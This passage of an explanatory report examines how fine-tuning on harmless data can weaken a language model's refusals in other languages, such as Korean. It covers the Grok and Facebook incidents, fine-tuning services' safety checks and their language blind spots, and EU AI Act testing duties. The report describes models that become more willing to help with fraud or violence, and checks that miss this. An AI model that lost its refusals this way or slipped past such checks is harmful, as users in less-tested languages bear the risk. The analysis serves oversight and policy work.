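For an 80% chance of detecting the pooled rise, an operator would need about 6,900 dangerous requests before fine-tuning and as many after it. The same chance of detecting the Korean rise would take only about 90 dangerous requests in Korean each time, but it is not practical for a small shop to wait for real customers to send even that many. If one message in a thousand is a dangerous request, about three million messages would arrive before 90 dangerous requests in Korean had come in.

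The average can improve while Korean gets worse. With the SafeGrad repair, Tiny Aya's flagged rate was 2.9 points lower than the original model's in English and 4.4 points higher in Korean. With the same mix of requests, the pooled rate would fall by about 2.7 points, so the operator could truthfully report that the product was safer overall.

### Grok's replies in Turkish and Polish

The closest public incident involving a chatbot had a different cause. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, insulted politicians in replies to users on X. Polskie Radio reported that it called the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, a traitor in answer to provocative prompts, but answered a neutral prompt in a more balanced way. In Turkey, it posted vulgarities about President Erdoğan and his late mother, according to media reports cited in Value the Markets' *Musk's AI company scrubs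 inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

xAI attributed Grok's behaviour that week, which included praise of Hitler, to a software update on 7 July, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. The update had let an outdated instruction into the system prompt, the text a chatbot receives before each conversation. xAI did not blame the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior*. Polskie Radio places the Polish replies in the same round of updates.

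By xAI's account, the change was an instruction, not fine-tuning. An instruction doesn't change the model's weights, and a company can delete it in minutes. But Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. There is also no sign that xAI meant the change for one country. The incident shows only that one central change can affect answers in several languages at once.

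People noticed the problem quickly because Grok's replies were public and some of their targets were heads of government. Neither of these would help the retailer's Korean customers. A Turkish court ordered a ban within two days of the update, and Poland planned to report Grok to the EU, according to a Reuters story cited in afaqs!'s *Elon Musk's Grok AI apologises for its horrific behaviour*.

### Facebook in Myanmar and Ethiopia

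Facebook's history shows who is hurt when a company offers a product in languages it can barely check. The cause was again different, because people wrote the harmful posts and critics say Facebook's software spread them, but nobody had trained a model for another market. The cases are therefore a precedent for neglect rather than for spillover.

In 2014, Facebook had one content reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. A second started in early 2015. Reviewers in Manila handled posts from Myanmar but could not read them, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). The army's campaign of killing and expulsion against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, began in August 2017. UN investigators later found that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred and that the company's response had been "slow and ineffective", according to Euronews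 (2018). The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the UN Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018) describes the similar response the investigators got when they reported content themselves.

Facebook had 99 Myanmar-language reviewers by November 2018, a spokesperson said in Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy*. The company could evidently find such reviewers, but it hired most of them after the atrocities.

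Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2021 that 87% of the company's spending against misinformation went on English content, although only 9% of users spoke English. In Ethiopia, Facebook's safety systems covered two of the six languages used on the platform, according to her testimony as reported in allAfrica's *Facebook's Lack of Content Control Stokes Violence in Ethiopia*.

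According to Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023), 85 languages are spoken in Ethiopia, and Facebook's owner, Meta, could moderate four of them. Meta first translated its content rules into Amharic in 2020, the year war broke out in the Tigray region. In an internal document from 2021, Meta rated its capacity to deal with violent content in Ethiopia at zero out of three. At the end of that year, Ethiopia had the lowest completion rate for user reports on Facebook, according to Digital Watch's *The consequences of Meta’s multilingual content moderation strategies*.

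Abrham Meareg was one of those who reported posts. In autumn 2021, posts gave the name, photo and workplace of his father, Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, and linked him to the Tigrayan side in the war. Abrham repeatedly asked Facebook to take them down. On 3 November, a group of men followed the professor home and shot him dead. Amnesty International concluded that Meta had contributed to abuses against Tigrayans. Meta told Amnesty that it disagreed with the findings but could not comment further because of pending litigation.

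The people harmed have so far had little success in making Meta pay. Rohingya plaintiffs sued the company in the United States, but a trial judge dismissed the case because it was filed too late, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. In April 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on a different ground in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), citing Section 230, a US law that protects online companies from claims over what their users post.

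Abrham Meareg and another Ethiopian, together with a Kenyan civil society group, sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022. Their demands included a $1.6 billion victims' fund. Meta argued that the dispute arose from Facebook's terms of service and belonged in a US court (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). The High Court kept the case because a centre in Nairobi was reviewing Facebook posts when the petitioners filed it. In November 2026, nearly four years after the filing, the two sides were still arguing over whether the petitioners could add new evidence.

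## What can each party see and control?

To find out whether fine-tuning caused a dangerous answer in Korean, someone has to ask the original and fine-tuned models the same question. Someone also has to change the fine-tuned model or switch it off to prevent another such answer. Who can do these things depends largely on who holds the model's weights, and there are three common arrangements. A business can pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model on the cloud company's servers. A model maker can build a version for one country itself. Or a developer can download an open model, fine-tune it and perhaps publish the result.

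| | Paid fine-tuning service | National version from the model maker | Open model or public adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the fine-tuned weights? | Usually the service | The model maker | Everyone who has downloaded them |
| Who sees the training data? | The fine-tuner, and the service's automatic checks | The model maker, and whoever supplies local material | The fine-tuner, unless it publishes the data |
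| Who can compare the model before and after? | The fine-tuner and the service | The model maker | Anyone with a suitable computer |
| Who can withdraw the model? | The service, or the fine-tuner | The model maker | Each holder, but only its own copy |

Outsiders can easily examine an open model, but its maker can't recall copies that others have downloaded. Hawkins and colleagues trained hundreds of versions of other companies' models, and those companies couldn't have deleted any of them from the researchers' computers. A company that offers its model as a paid service can switch off a faulty version for all users at once. But an outsider who questions a shop's assistant rarely knows which model it runs on, let alone how that model answered before the shop fine-tuned it.

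### Inside a fine-tuning service

Cloud companies advertise fine-tuning as a way to adapt a model to a particular language or culture, a use that can cause spillover. Microsoft, for example, recommends it for "Language or Cultural Adaptation" where a general-purpose model falls short. The customer uploads examples and can use the resulting model but usually cannot copy it. According to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, AWS stores and manages models customized on Amazon's Bedrock service. The service terms forbid customers to extract a model's weights.

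Bedrock also offers models from other companies, and those companies cannot access the versions that customers make. AWS promises not to access or use a customer's version either, except to run the service or obey the law. AWS may tell the model maker how a customer uses the model, but without including the customer's content. If the retailer fine-tuned another company's model on Bedrock and the Korean answers got worse, the model maker would probably learn of it only if somebody told them.

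Conversations are nearly as private. For the first generation of Amazon's Nova models, AWS promises in *Responsible use* that Bedrock does not store or review customers' prompts or the model's answers, though software may still scan them for abuse. Customers can keep their own records, so the only record of what the retailer's assistant told people in Korean may be one the retailer chose to keep.

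A shop's training examples may contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, and few businesses would give those to a model maker that might also compete with them. But the fine-tuning service can test the finished model's safety without anyone reading customer data. It can send the model its own dangerous requests and grade the answers automatically, as at least two companies do.

### What the automatic checks can catch

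Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks. Before training, software scans the customer's examples for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness. If it finds too much, the job fails. After training, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the finished model and looks for the same four kinds of harm in its answers. If the model produces too many, the customer cannot deploy it. Customers can't change the limits. This version of the document dates from when GPT-4o was the most advanced model Microsoft's customers could fine-tune.

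OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories in which the company tests a finished model, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing crimes. If the model fails more tests in any category than that category's limit allows, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which category it failed. In May 2026 a user of OpenAI's community forum complained of errors in a check called "refusals_v3", so the company apparently tests refusals specifically.

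Neither company names the languages in which it runs these tests, so a customer can't tell whether they cover dozens of languages or only English. The closest disclosure is in an older copy of Google Cloud's guidance, where Google acknowledged that most of its benchmarks, and all of its fairness evaluations, were in American English. Those were tests of Gemini itself, not of customers' versions.

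The retailer's model could easily pass both checks. The scan of the training data would find nothing, because exchanges about returns and lost passwords are harmless. The examples in the spillover experiments were harmless too. The test of the finished model could catch the Korean change only if it included Korean requests, used a judge that understands Korean, and had a category for the harm. Help with writing a fake delivery notice probably counts as illicit advice under OpenAI's categories, but it fits none of Microsoft's four.

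Even a test in Korean might miss the change, because both companies describe fixed limits rather than a comparison with the base model. A base model's rate of harmful answers varies widely by language. In tests by Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, the original Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers more than fifty times as often in Latvian as in English. If a service applied one limit to both languages, a limit low enough to protect English speakers would block every Latvian version, even one somewhat safer than the original. A limit high enough to allow the original model in Latvian would let the English rate rise to the same level. Comparing each version with the base model in the same language would avoid both errors.

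A fine-tuning service could check how training affects the model in each language without knowing much about the customer's business. When the customer uploads the data, the service could ask which languages the users will write in, then test the model in those languages before and after training. Running the tests would be a small job for a cloud company. Finding reliable judges for each language would be harder, but a large service could pay to find them once and use them for thousands of customers.

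Keeping the test scores would also help, because Microsoft logs only whether a model was deployable. If a Korean customer complained a year later, the log would show that the model had passed, but not by how much or whether anyone had tested it in Korean.

### What the customer can test and adjust

All these companies expect customers to do some testing. OpenAI tells them to run their own evaluations and suggests setting aside some of the training examples to compare the new model with the old one. That is a sensible way to measure whether the model has learned its job, but the retailer's training examples are in English and Chinese, so the comparison would contain no Korean. It would probably contain no dangerous requests either.

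Google makes testing optional for customers who fine-tune Gemini. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an automatic evaluation at the end of a training job, available as a preview feature in one American region. The sample code grades the answers on fluency. In the console, customers can upload a dataset and try the finished model without the model having to pass a safety test, although Google may run checks that the document does not describe.

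Microsoft lets customers run its safety evaluators on their own test questions. It also offers an agent that automatically attacks a system to look for weaknesses. The retailer could write a hundred dangerous requests in Korean, send them to both models and have Microsoft's software grade the answers, but it would still need a Korean reader to check the grading.

Most services also put filters around the model, which can block a dangerous answer however fine-tuning has changed the weights. Customers often control these filters too. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes content filters whose limits the customer sets. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025), approved businesses can adjust how Nova moderates content on safety, sensitive topics, fairness and security, but cannot change the controls that protect children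 and privacy. A filter helps the Korean customer only if it works in Korean, and many filters are weaker outside English. The filter is also separate from the model, so a developer who downloads the weights and runs them elsewhere does so without the service's filter.

### What the terms say about responsibility

Amazon says it shares responsibility for safety with customers, but its terms assign most of that responsibility to them. Its responsible AI policy makes "you and your end users" responsible for all advice given and all decisions made with its AI services. Customers must also ensure they comply with the EU AI Act. AWS requires testing and human oversight when customers use AI for consequential decisions, such as hiring, lending or medical advice. A shop's help desk would normally fall outside that category, so the retailer gets only general advice to check that the answers are accurate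 and suitable. Anthropic's terms for its models on Bedrock, which appear in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, also leave customers to judge whether the answers suit their purpose.

The phrase "your end users" includes the Korean speaker who asked about a coat. That person has almost certainly never seen Amazon's terms, and whether such a clause can bind them is a question for liability law.

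A customer can also lose legal protection by fine-tuning a model. AWS promises to defend customers against claims that the output of certain Amazon models infringes copyright or other intellectual property. The promise does not apply if the customer has fine-tuned the model and the infringement would not have occurred without the fine-tuning. To apply this exception, the parties need to know how the original model would have behaved. A user injured by a dangerous answer would need to know the same thing. The promise covers only intellectual property, so it would not help the retailer with a claim for injury.

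The AI company Thinking Machines Lab runs a training service called Tinker, which opened to everyone in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A developer writes a short program, and Tinker manages the many chips needed to train a LoRA adapter. The company's *Service Terms of Use*, last updated in January 2026, state that it has no responsibility or liability to customers for the creation of fine-tuned models. They also state that it may monitor what customers do but has no duty to, and that it supplies the models "as is".

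Financial liability is also uneven. Each side's total liability to the other is capped at $100 or the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is more. If the retailer had spent $60 on training and the service failed, the retailer could normally recover no more than $100. But if an injured person sued Thinking Machines over the retailer's model, the retailer would have to cover the company's losses and legal costs without a cap. The cap also doesn't apply to gross negligence, fraud, wilful misconduct or breaking the law, and a large customer can negotiate its own agreement.

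Such terms have some justification, because a company that sells training by the hour doesn't know whether the resulting model will answer questions about coats or chemistry, or in which countries. The customer knows this or could find out, but usually can't see how the base model performed in each language or what the service's own tests covered. Thinking Machines also forbids customers to use its services for benchmarking or competitive analysis of the service. A retailer may evaluate its own model, since Tinker offers that as a feature, but a researcher who wanted to publish a comparison of how several services handle Korean might need permission first.

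### OpenAI stops selling fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it barred organisations that had never used the service, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 2 July it also barred those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models they are built on.

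OpenAI gave commercial reasons for shutting down self-serve fine-tuning. It told developers by email that newer models follow instructions much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". It therefore sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning. Sawers (2026) quotes the email in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, on the blog of the software company Tessl. The quoted passages do not mention safety.

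The change should still reduce one source of spillover. A retailer that writes its returns policy into a prompt doesn't alter the model's weights, so there is no altered model to cause problems in Korean. A prompt can also have side effects in other languages, as xAI found with Grok, but the retailer can read it and delete it. But some businesses that still want fine-tuning will go to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and others will fine-tune an open model on their own computers, where no other company can stop a bad result from reaching the public. Nobody has published figures on how many are choosing each option.

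OpenAI has also been closing Evals, its tool for customers to test their models. Under OpenAI's timetable, existing tests became read-only on 31 October 2026 and the tool was due to shut on 30 November. Customers can still test their models with Promptfoo, the program OpenAI directs them to, but those with fine-tuned models have to move their tests while the models are still in use.

The service can shut down old fine-tuned versions by retiring their base models. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the end date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. It gives at least six months' notice for most models, emails the customers who use them, and can act faster if safety requires it. Makers of open models have no comparable list of users and no comparable way to shut old versions down.

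But each retirement also forces a customer into the fourth route, a new model under an old product. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.4 nano as the replacement for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, but its fine-tuning guide lists only GPT-4.1 models for this kind of training. The retailer therefore could not repeat its fine-tuning on the replacement through OpenAI. It would have to turn its training examples into instructions, then check how the new model answers in Korean when given them.

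Another seller may keep the same model available for longer. Microsoft will let customers run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o until 31 March 2027, according to a post on its developer blog by davevoutila (2026), *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. The post reports that hundreds of customers have processed trillions of tokens, or word fragments. That is few customers for such a well-known model, but one customer may serve millions of people.

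### National versions

A model maker that adapts its own model for a country has the base model, the altered model and the tools to test both, so it is in the best position to look for spillover. OpenAI published its policy on adapting its models for particular countries on 6 February 2026. It said it was testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, which uses the local curriculum and teaching methods, and exploring pilots with other countries.

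On the same day, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, for the news site Semafor, that OpenAI was building a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. Its partner is G42, an AI conglomerate whose chairman is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. The companies were still working out the details, but Albergotti expected the model to be fine-tuned for fluency in the local Arabic dialect and said it might restrict some content. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped its answers would be consistent with the monarchy's political line. The ordinary ChatGPT would remain available in the country, with notices where local law restricts an answer.

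OpenAI does not retrain the whole model for the UAE version because that would cost too much. Albergotti writes that the company adds "new layers" in post-training, the stage at which developers shape how a trained model behaves. That could mean adapters like those in the spillover experiments or some other form of fine-tuning. Either way, the UAE version would be a separate model, so training it would not by itself change ChatGPT for anyone else.

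OpenAI makes some promises about every deployment of its models, including those for governments. It promises to protect users' privacy and not to allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or to be used for manipulation or for excluding people on a large scale. It makes further promises only about products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. In those products, localisation may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts, and people should have easy access to safety-critical information. If OpenAI leaves something out of an answer because of a local law, the answer must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

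Suppose a student in Estonia who speaks Russian at home, as many people there do, asks the school's version a question in Russian. This is the retailer's situation again, because OpenAI adapted the student's model with Estonian material in mind. If the adaptation made the model more willing to explain in Russian how to hurt someone, the model would break the rule against enabling violence, which applies in every language. But OpenAI does not promise to test for this or to publish results by language. The rule describes how the model should behave, and the student has no way to check whether it does.

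An English-speaking employee of the UAE government would have less protection. If the political line came from fine-tuning, it might spread beyond Arabic, as the slant in Weeber and colleagues' experiment spread beyond English. Nobody has tested this with Arabic or with a model of ChatGPT's size, and OpenAI might use instructions or filters instead of fine-tuning. The rule about the balance of facts would forbid such a slant in the consumer ChatGPT, but it may not cover a version built for a government's own staff, because OpenAI's policy does not specify whether that counts as a direct consumer product. The same doubt applies to the Estonian pilot, which is part of ChatGPT Edu, a product for schools and universities.

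Neither project affects a person in Seoul who uses the ordinary ChatGPT, as long as both stay separate from the global model. The policy describes local versions as benefiting from the global model, but it does not rule out using local changes in the global model. A model maker might well decide that the Estonian lessons had improved the model's teaching in general and add them to the next global release. The usual pre-release checks would then be the only protection for everyone else.

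The promise to tell users about missing content would not help them with spillover. OpenAI can label an answer it has deliberately restricted because it knows about the restriction, but it would not know to label a change that nobody intended or noticed.

Those affected also have little chance to find out themselves. A journalist could ask the ordinary ChatGPT the same question in Korean before and after an update and publish the difference. Journalists presumably can't use a version for government staff, so only OpenAI and its partner could compare that version's answers. OpenAI says it will share more about localisation as it learns. The most useful thing it could share would be refusal rates for each language before and after the adaptation.

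### Public adapters and their licences

A developer can fine-tune an open model without any company's permission or any service checking the result. The developer can then upload the adapter to Hugging Face, ideally with a model card that lists the base model, training data, languages and licence. Hugging Face will host the files even if the card is mostly blank or missing.

Models trained on paid services can end up in these collections too. Tinker lets customers download the weights of some open models after training, and Thinking Machines can't switch off the downloaded copies. In July 2026 the company released its own model, Inkling. Its weights are on Hugging Face, and customers can fine-tune it on Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Thinking Machines therefore makes the model, runs a service for fine-tuning it, and distributes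 copies that it can't recall.

Inkling also shows that a model's recorded ancestry can be incomplete. In the last phase of training Inkling, Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A model can pick up habits from another model's answers without inheriting its weights, so someone who traced Inkling's descendants only through their base models would miss the connection to Kimi K2.5. The next user of Inkling would have to learn about it from the news or the documentation.

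A model maker can attach conditions to copies it cannot control. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, dated 15 July 2026, covers the company's released weights and any modified version. Whoever puts such a model into a product must tell the product's users about "any known material limitations or risks". If the retailer built its assistant on Inkling and discovered that fine-tuning had made the Korean answers less safe, it would probably have to warn Korean customers or fix the model.

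The policy covers only "known" problems and doesn't require testing, so a retailer that finds a problem by testing its assistant in Korean has to disclose it, while one that never tests has nothing to disclose. On this point, the policy favors careless businesses over careful ones. Requiring deployers to name the languages they have tested would remove that advantage, and they could do so in one line on a web page.

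Conditions like these also tend to get lost as developers build on one another's models. Laufer and colleagues found that licences on Hugging Face drift from restrictive to more permissive with successive models, often in violation of the original terms. Suppose someone fine-tunes Tiny Aya, which Cohere does not license for commercial use, and labels the result as free for any purpose. The original restriction may well still apply in law, but a shop that reads only the new label will not know about it. The shop would also miss any warning about untested languages that the original licence had required.

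People who download an adapter have to get the base model separately, which gives them a chance to see its original terms. If someone merges the adapter into the base model and uploads the result, people who download the merged model don't get that chance.

### Why a fix may not reach the copies

Suppose Cohere discovers that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens Tiny Aya's refusals in Korean, and releases a corrected base model that resists the effect. The retailer has to retrain its adapter, because it trained the current one for the old weights. A firm that downloaded a merged model keeps the old weights until it replaces the whole file. Compressed copies have to be remade from the new version. These updates happen only if someone at each firm knows about the correction and has the time and the original training data to act on it.

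Telling them is difficult too. A paid service has its customers' email addresses, but a maker of open models often has only a download count, although some require people to register first. Cohere can find public models built on its own when their model cards name the base model, but it can't trace them past a missing card, and it can't find private copies this way.

IBM could warn every developer who had built directly on the Granite model with five generations of descendants, and those developers could pass the warning on. If each developer in the chain had an even chance of passing it to the next, a developer in the fifth generation would hear of it only one time in sixteen. These odds are invented. IBM could also post the warning on the original model's page, but a firm that has downloaded a third-generation descendant may not know to look there.

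Warnings also have to reach the companies upstream. The travel agency that reuses the retailer's adapter may be the first to see a dangerous Korean answer. It could comment on the adapter's page, but the uploader may have moved on to other work, and Cohere would not be notified. The AI Act partly determines whether anyone in the chain has a legal duty to pass such information on.

Deleting the adapter would stop new downloads from that page but leave every existing copy running. It could even make things worse for people who still depend on those copies, because it would also remove the model card. If the card had a note about Korean, an engineer investigating why the assistant had become so compliant could no longer find it.

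## What does the EU AI Act require to be tested, by whom and in which languages?

The EU's AI Act does not require anyone to test the retailer's assistant in Korean. Its testing duties fall mainly on companies that make the most capable models or offer AI for sensitive uses such as hiring. The assistant is a small model that answers questions about returns, so those duties don't apply to it. Where the Act requires tests, which languages must be tested depends largely on how the company describes its product's purpose.

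The Act entered into force in August 2024. Amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Act has separate rules for models and for systems built from them. Tiny Aya is a model, and the retailer's assistant, with its instructions, filters and chat window, is a system. A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. Cohere is therefore the provider of Tiny Aya, and if the retailer offers its assistant to customers in the EU, it is the provider of the assistant.

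The retailer already has one duty. Article 50 requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes, and the amendments did not postpone this one. The retailer must therefore make sure a Korean-speaking customer knows that a machine is answering, but nobody has to check its answers.

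### What model makers must document

The Act's basic rules on models cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test. A model that generates text or speech counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. For some large language models, the Commission lets companies approximate that number as

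C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training. Tiny Aya has 3.35 billion parameters, so it passes the test if Cohere trained it on more than about 5 trillion tokens. One of the Commission's worked examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, comes to 7.5 × 10²² and falls short. But the test is only a guide, and a model below the line still counts if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The guidelines are not binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

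If Tiny Aya counts, Article 53 requires Cohere to prepare two sets of documents. One describes how Cohere trained and tested the model, with the results, and goes to the authorities if they ask. The other goes to companies that build systems on the model, and must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations". The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page does not mention languages for either set.

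The retailer has no right to the first set, which contains the test results. It could argue that weak refusals in Korean are a limitation it needed to know about. But Cohere can describe only the limitations it knows of, and Article 53 does not require it to look for more. The European Commission's published answers to common questions list what builders should receive. The list includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and the origin of its training data, but not safety results by language.

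Makers of open models can be exempt from both sets of documents if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, but the exemption doesn't cover the most capable models. The Commission specifies that a ban on commercial use disqualifies a licence, so Cohere gets no exemption for Tiny Aya. IBM probably gets one for Granite 4.1, which has a permissive licence. The Act therefore probably requires more documentation for Tiny Aya, even though the shop may not use it commercially. IBM would still have to publish information about how to use its model, which the Commission takes to include its capabilities and limitations.

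The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to fix or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company that builds on a model can file a formal complaint against the model's maker. The retailer could complain if Cohere refused to send it any documentation, but it probably couldn't complain only because Cohere had never tested the model's refusals in Korean.

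### Which models their makers must test

Article 55 contains the main testing duty in the Act's rules on models. It applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A model of Tiny Aya's size would have to be trained on about 500 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

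The makers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and reduce the risks they find. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu does not mention languages. The duty covers the large commercial models but not the small open models in which researchers have found this kind of spillover. No published experiment has looked for it in the large commercial models.

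The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out in more detail what companies that sign its safety chapter must do. Its main rule on evaluations requires tests "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk". A modality is a type of input or output, such as text, sound or images. Korean text and English text are the same modality, so this rule does not by itself require a test in each language.

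Other parts of the Code make English-only testing harder to defend. Signatories' test results must be a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A company can show this by recording how the test differs from real use and how varied the test is. A company whose users write in fifty languages would struggle to show this with English prompts alone. Signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable model versions, so these evaluators could test in Korean even if the company did not. Signatories must not retaliate against the evaluators for publishing their findings.

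An earlier draft of the Code required multilingual evaluations. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, industry commenters objected that too few good tests exist outside English. They wanted the requirement to cover only the languages a company claims to support, rather than all major European languages. Their version would have served Korean speakers better than a list of European languages, because many models officially support Korean.

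The Code also focuses on very large dangers, four of which signatories must consider in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control over AI, large-scale cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people. They must look for other systemic risks too, and the Code mentions discrimination as one possible source. But a model becoming slightly more likely to write fake delivery notices in Korean would probably not count as a systemic risk.

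### When a fine-tuner becomes responsible for the model

The Act recognises that fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but it does not specify when. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a fine-tuner becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, this happens when the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the fine-tuner cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, or about 3.3 × 10²².

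The retailer comes nowhere near this. In the experiment that most resembles its case, Nikkumbh and colleagues used 1,747 training examples. If we assume 300 tokens per example and three passes through the data, that makes about 1.6 million tokens, and the Commission's formula gives

6 × 3.35 billion × 1.6 million ≈ 3 × 10¹⁶ operations

This estimate is about a millionth of the fallback threshold, and it is slightly high because LoRA skips part of the work. To cross the threshold, the laptop that finished a run of this size in about 78 minutes would have to run for about 150 years, or the retailer would need more than 1.8 billion training examples.

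| Operations | What the figure represents |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁶ | The retailer's fine-tuning |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | One pass through 80,000 examples with an 8-billion-parameter model |
| 3.3 × 10²² | Fallback threshold for fine-tuning an ordinary general-purpose model |
| 10²³ | Rough test for a general-purpose model |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Fallback threshold for fine-tuning a model with systemic risk |
| 10²⁵ | The Act presumes systemic risk |

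The second row roughly matches the scale of Shin and Hwang's experiments, again at 300 tokens per example. Their training more than tripled the share of one model's Korean answers that were unsafe, but each pass through the data used only about 1/29,000 of the compute set as the fallback threshold.

The travel agency that blends two downloaded adapters does not become the provider of a new model either, because blending takes almost no computing. Even if the agency had to count the training of both adapters, and each was as small as the retailer's, the total would be around two millionths of the threshold.

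Even if a fine-tuner became the model's provider under the Act, that would not require anyone to test the model in Korean. The fine-tuner would have to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. It would have to evaluate the model only if the original had systemic risk.

### When the model maker does the fine-tuning

The Commission treats any further training by a model's maker, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the one-third threshold applies only to other companies. The maker does not take on a new model's duties each time it fine-tunes, but it keeps all its existing ones. It must update its documentation and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing and reducing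 that risk.

OpenAI's pilot for students in Estonia, an EU country, is an example. If the underlying model has systemic risk, as OpenAI's leading models presumably do, OpenAI must keep assessing it, including the Estonian version. But Samwald and colleagues focus mainly on versions that are the most advanced, have the fewest safeguards or are widely used, and a school pilot may be none of these. Even if OpenAI assessed the Estonian version, it would be looking for systemic risks, so it might well miss a change that made the model more willing to explain in Russian how to hurt a classmate.

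When a company fine-tunes a model through a paid service, it is less clear who has modified the model. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. A retailer that uses OpenAI's fine-tuning service uploads examples but never holds the weights. If regulators decided OpenAI had made the change, the retailer's version would be part of OpenAI's model, and OpenAI's continuing duties would cover it. If they decided the retailer had made it, the retailer would have no duties as a model provider, because the change would fall far below the threshold.

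The modifier is harder still to identify on Amazon's Bedrock. When a customer fine-tunes another company's model there, the customer chooses the data, AWS holds the resulting weights, and the model maker cannot see the result. The guidelines do not specify which of the three is the modifier and call for a case-by-case decision.

### Why the threshold is so high

The European Commission's main reason for the threshold is proportionality. In its answers to common questions, it says it wants the "vast majority of developers" to be able to build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". Even a small firm can also estimate computing fairly easily. The threshold is relative to the computing used to train the original model because the same modification takes more computing on a larger model, so a single fixed limit would catch people who modify large models sooner. The Commission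 accepts that few modifications meet the threshold today and describes it as a rule for the future.

There are good reasons not to treat small fine-tuners as providers. If everyone who uploaded an adapter to Hugging Face became a provider, they would all have to write a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, but they still wouldn't have to test the model in other languages, such as Korean.

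The objection to the threshold is that a small update can change behaviour a great deal, as the Korean results showed. The amount of computing used in training is a poor guide to what the training changed. In Nikkumbh and colleagues' tests of training length, the largest Korean rise came from a run with about half the usual computing. That could be chance, but it suggests a lower threshold would not reliably separate risky updates from safe ones.

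The Commission calls computing an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. It is looking for other measures and may take benchmarks into account when it decides which models are general-purpose. Better measures of those properties could still miss a change in safety, because a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests in Korean may be just as general and capable as before. To catch that change, the rule would have to depend on how the model behaves in the languages its users speak.

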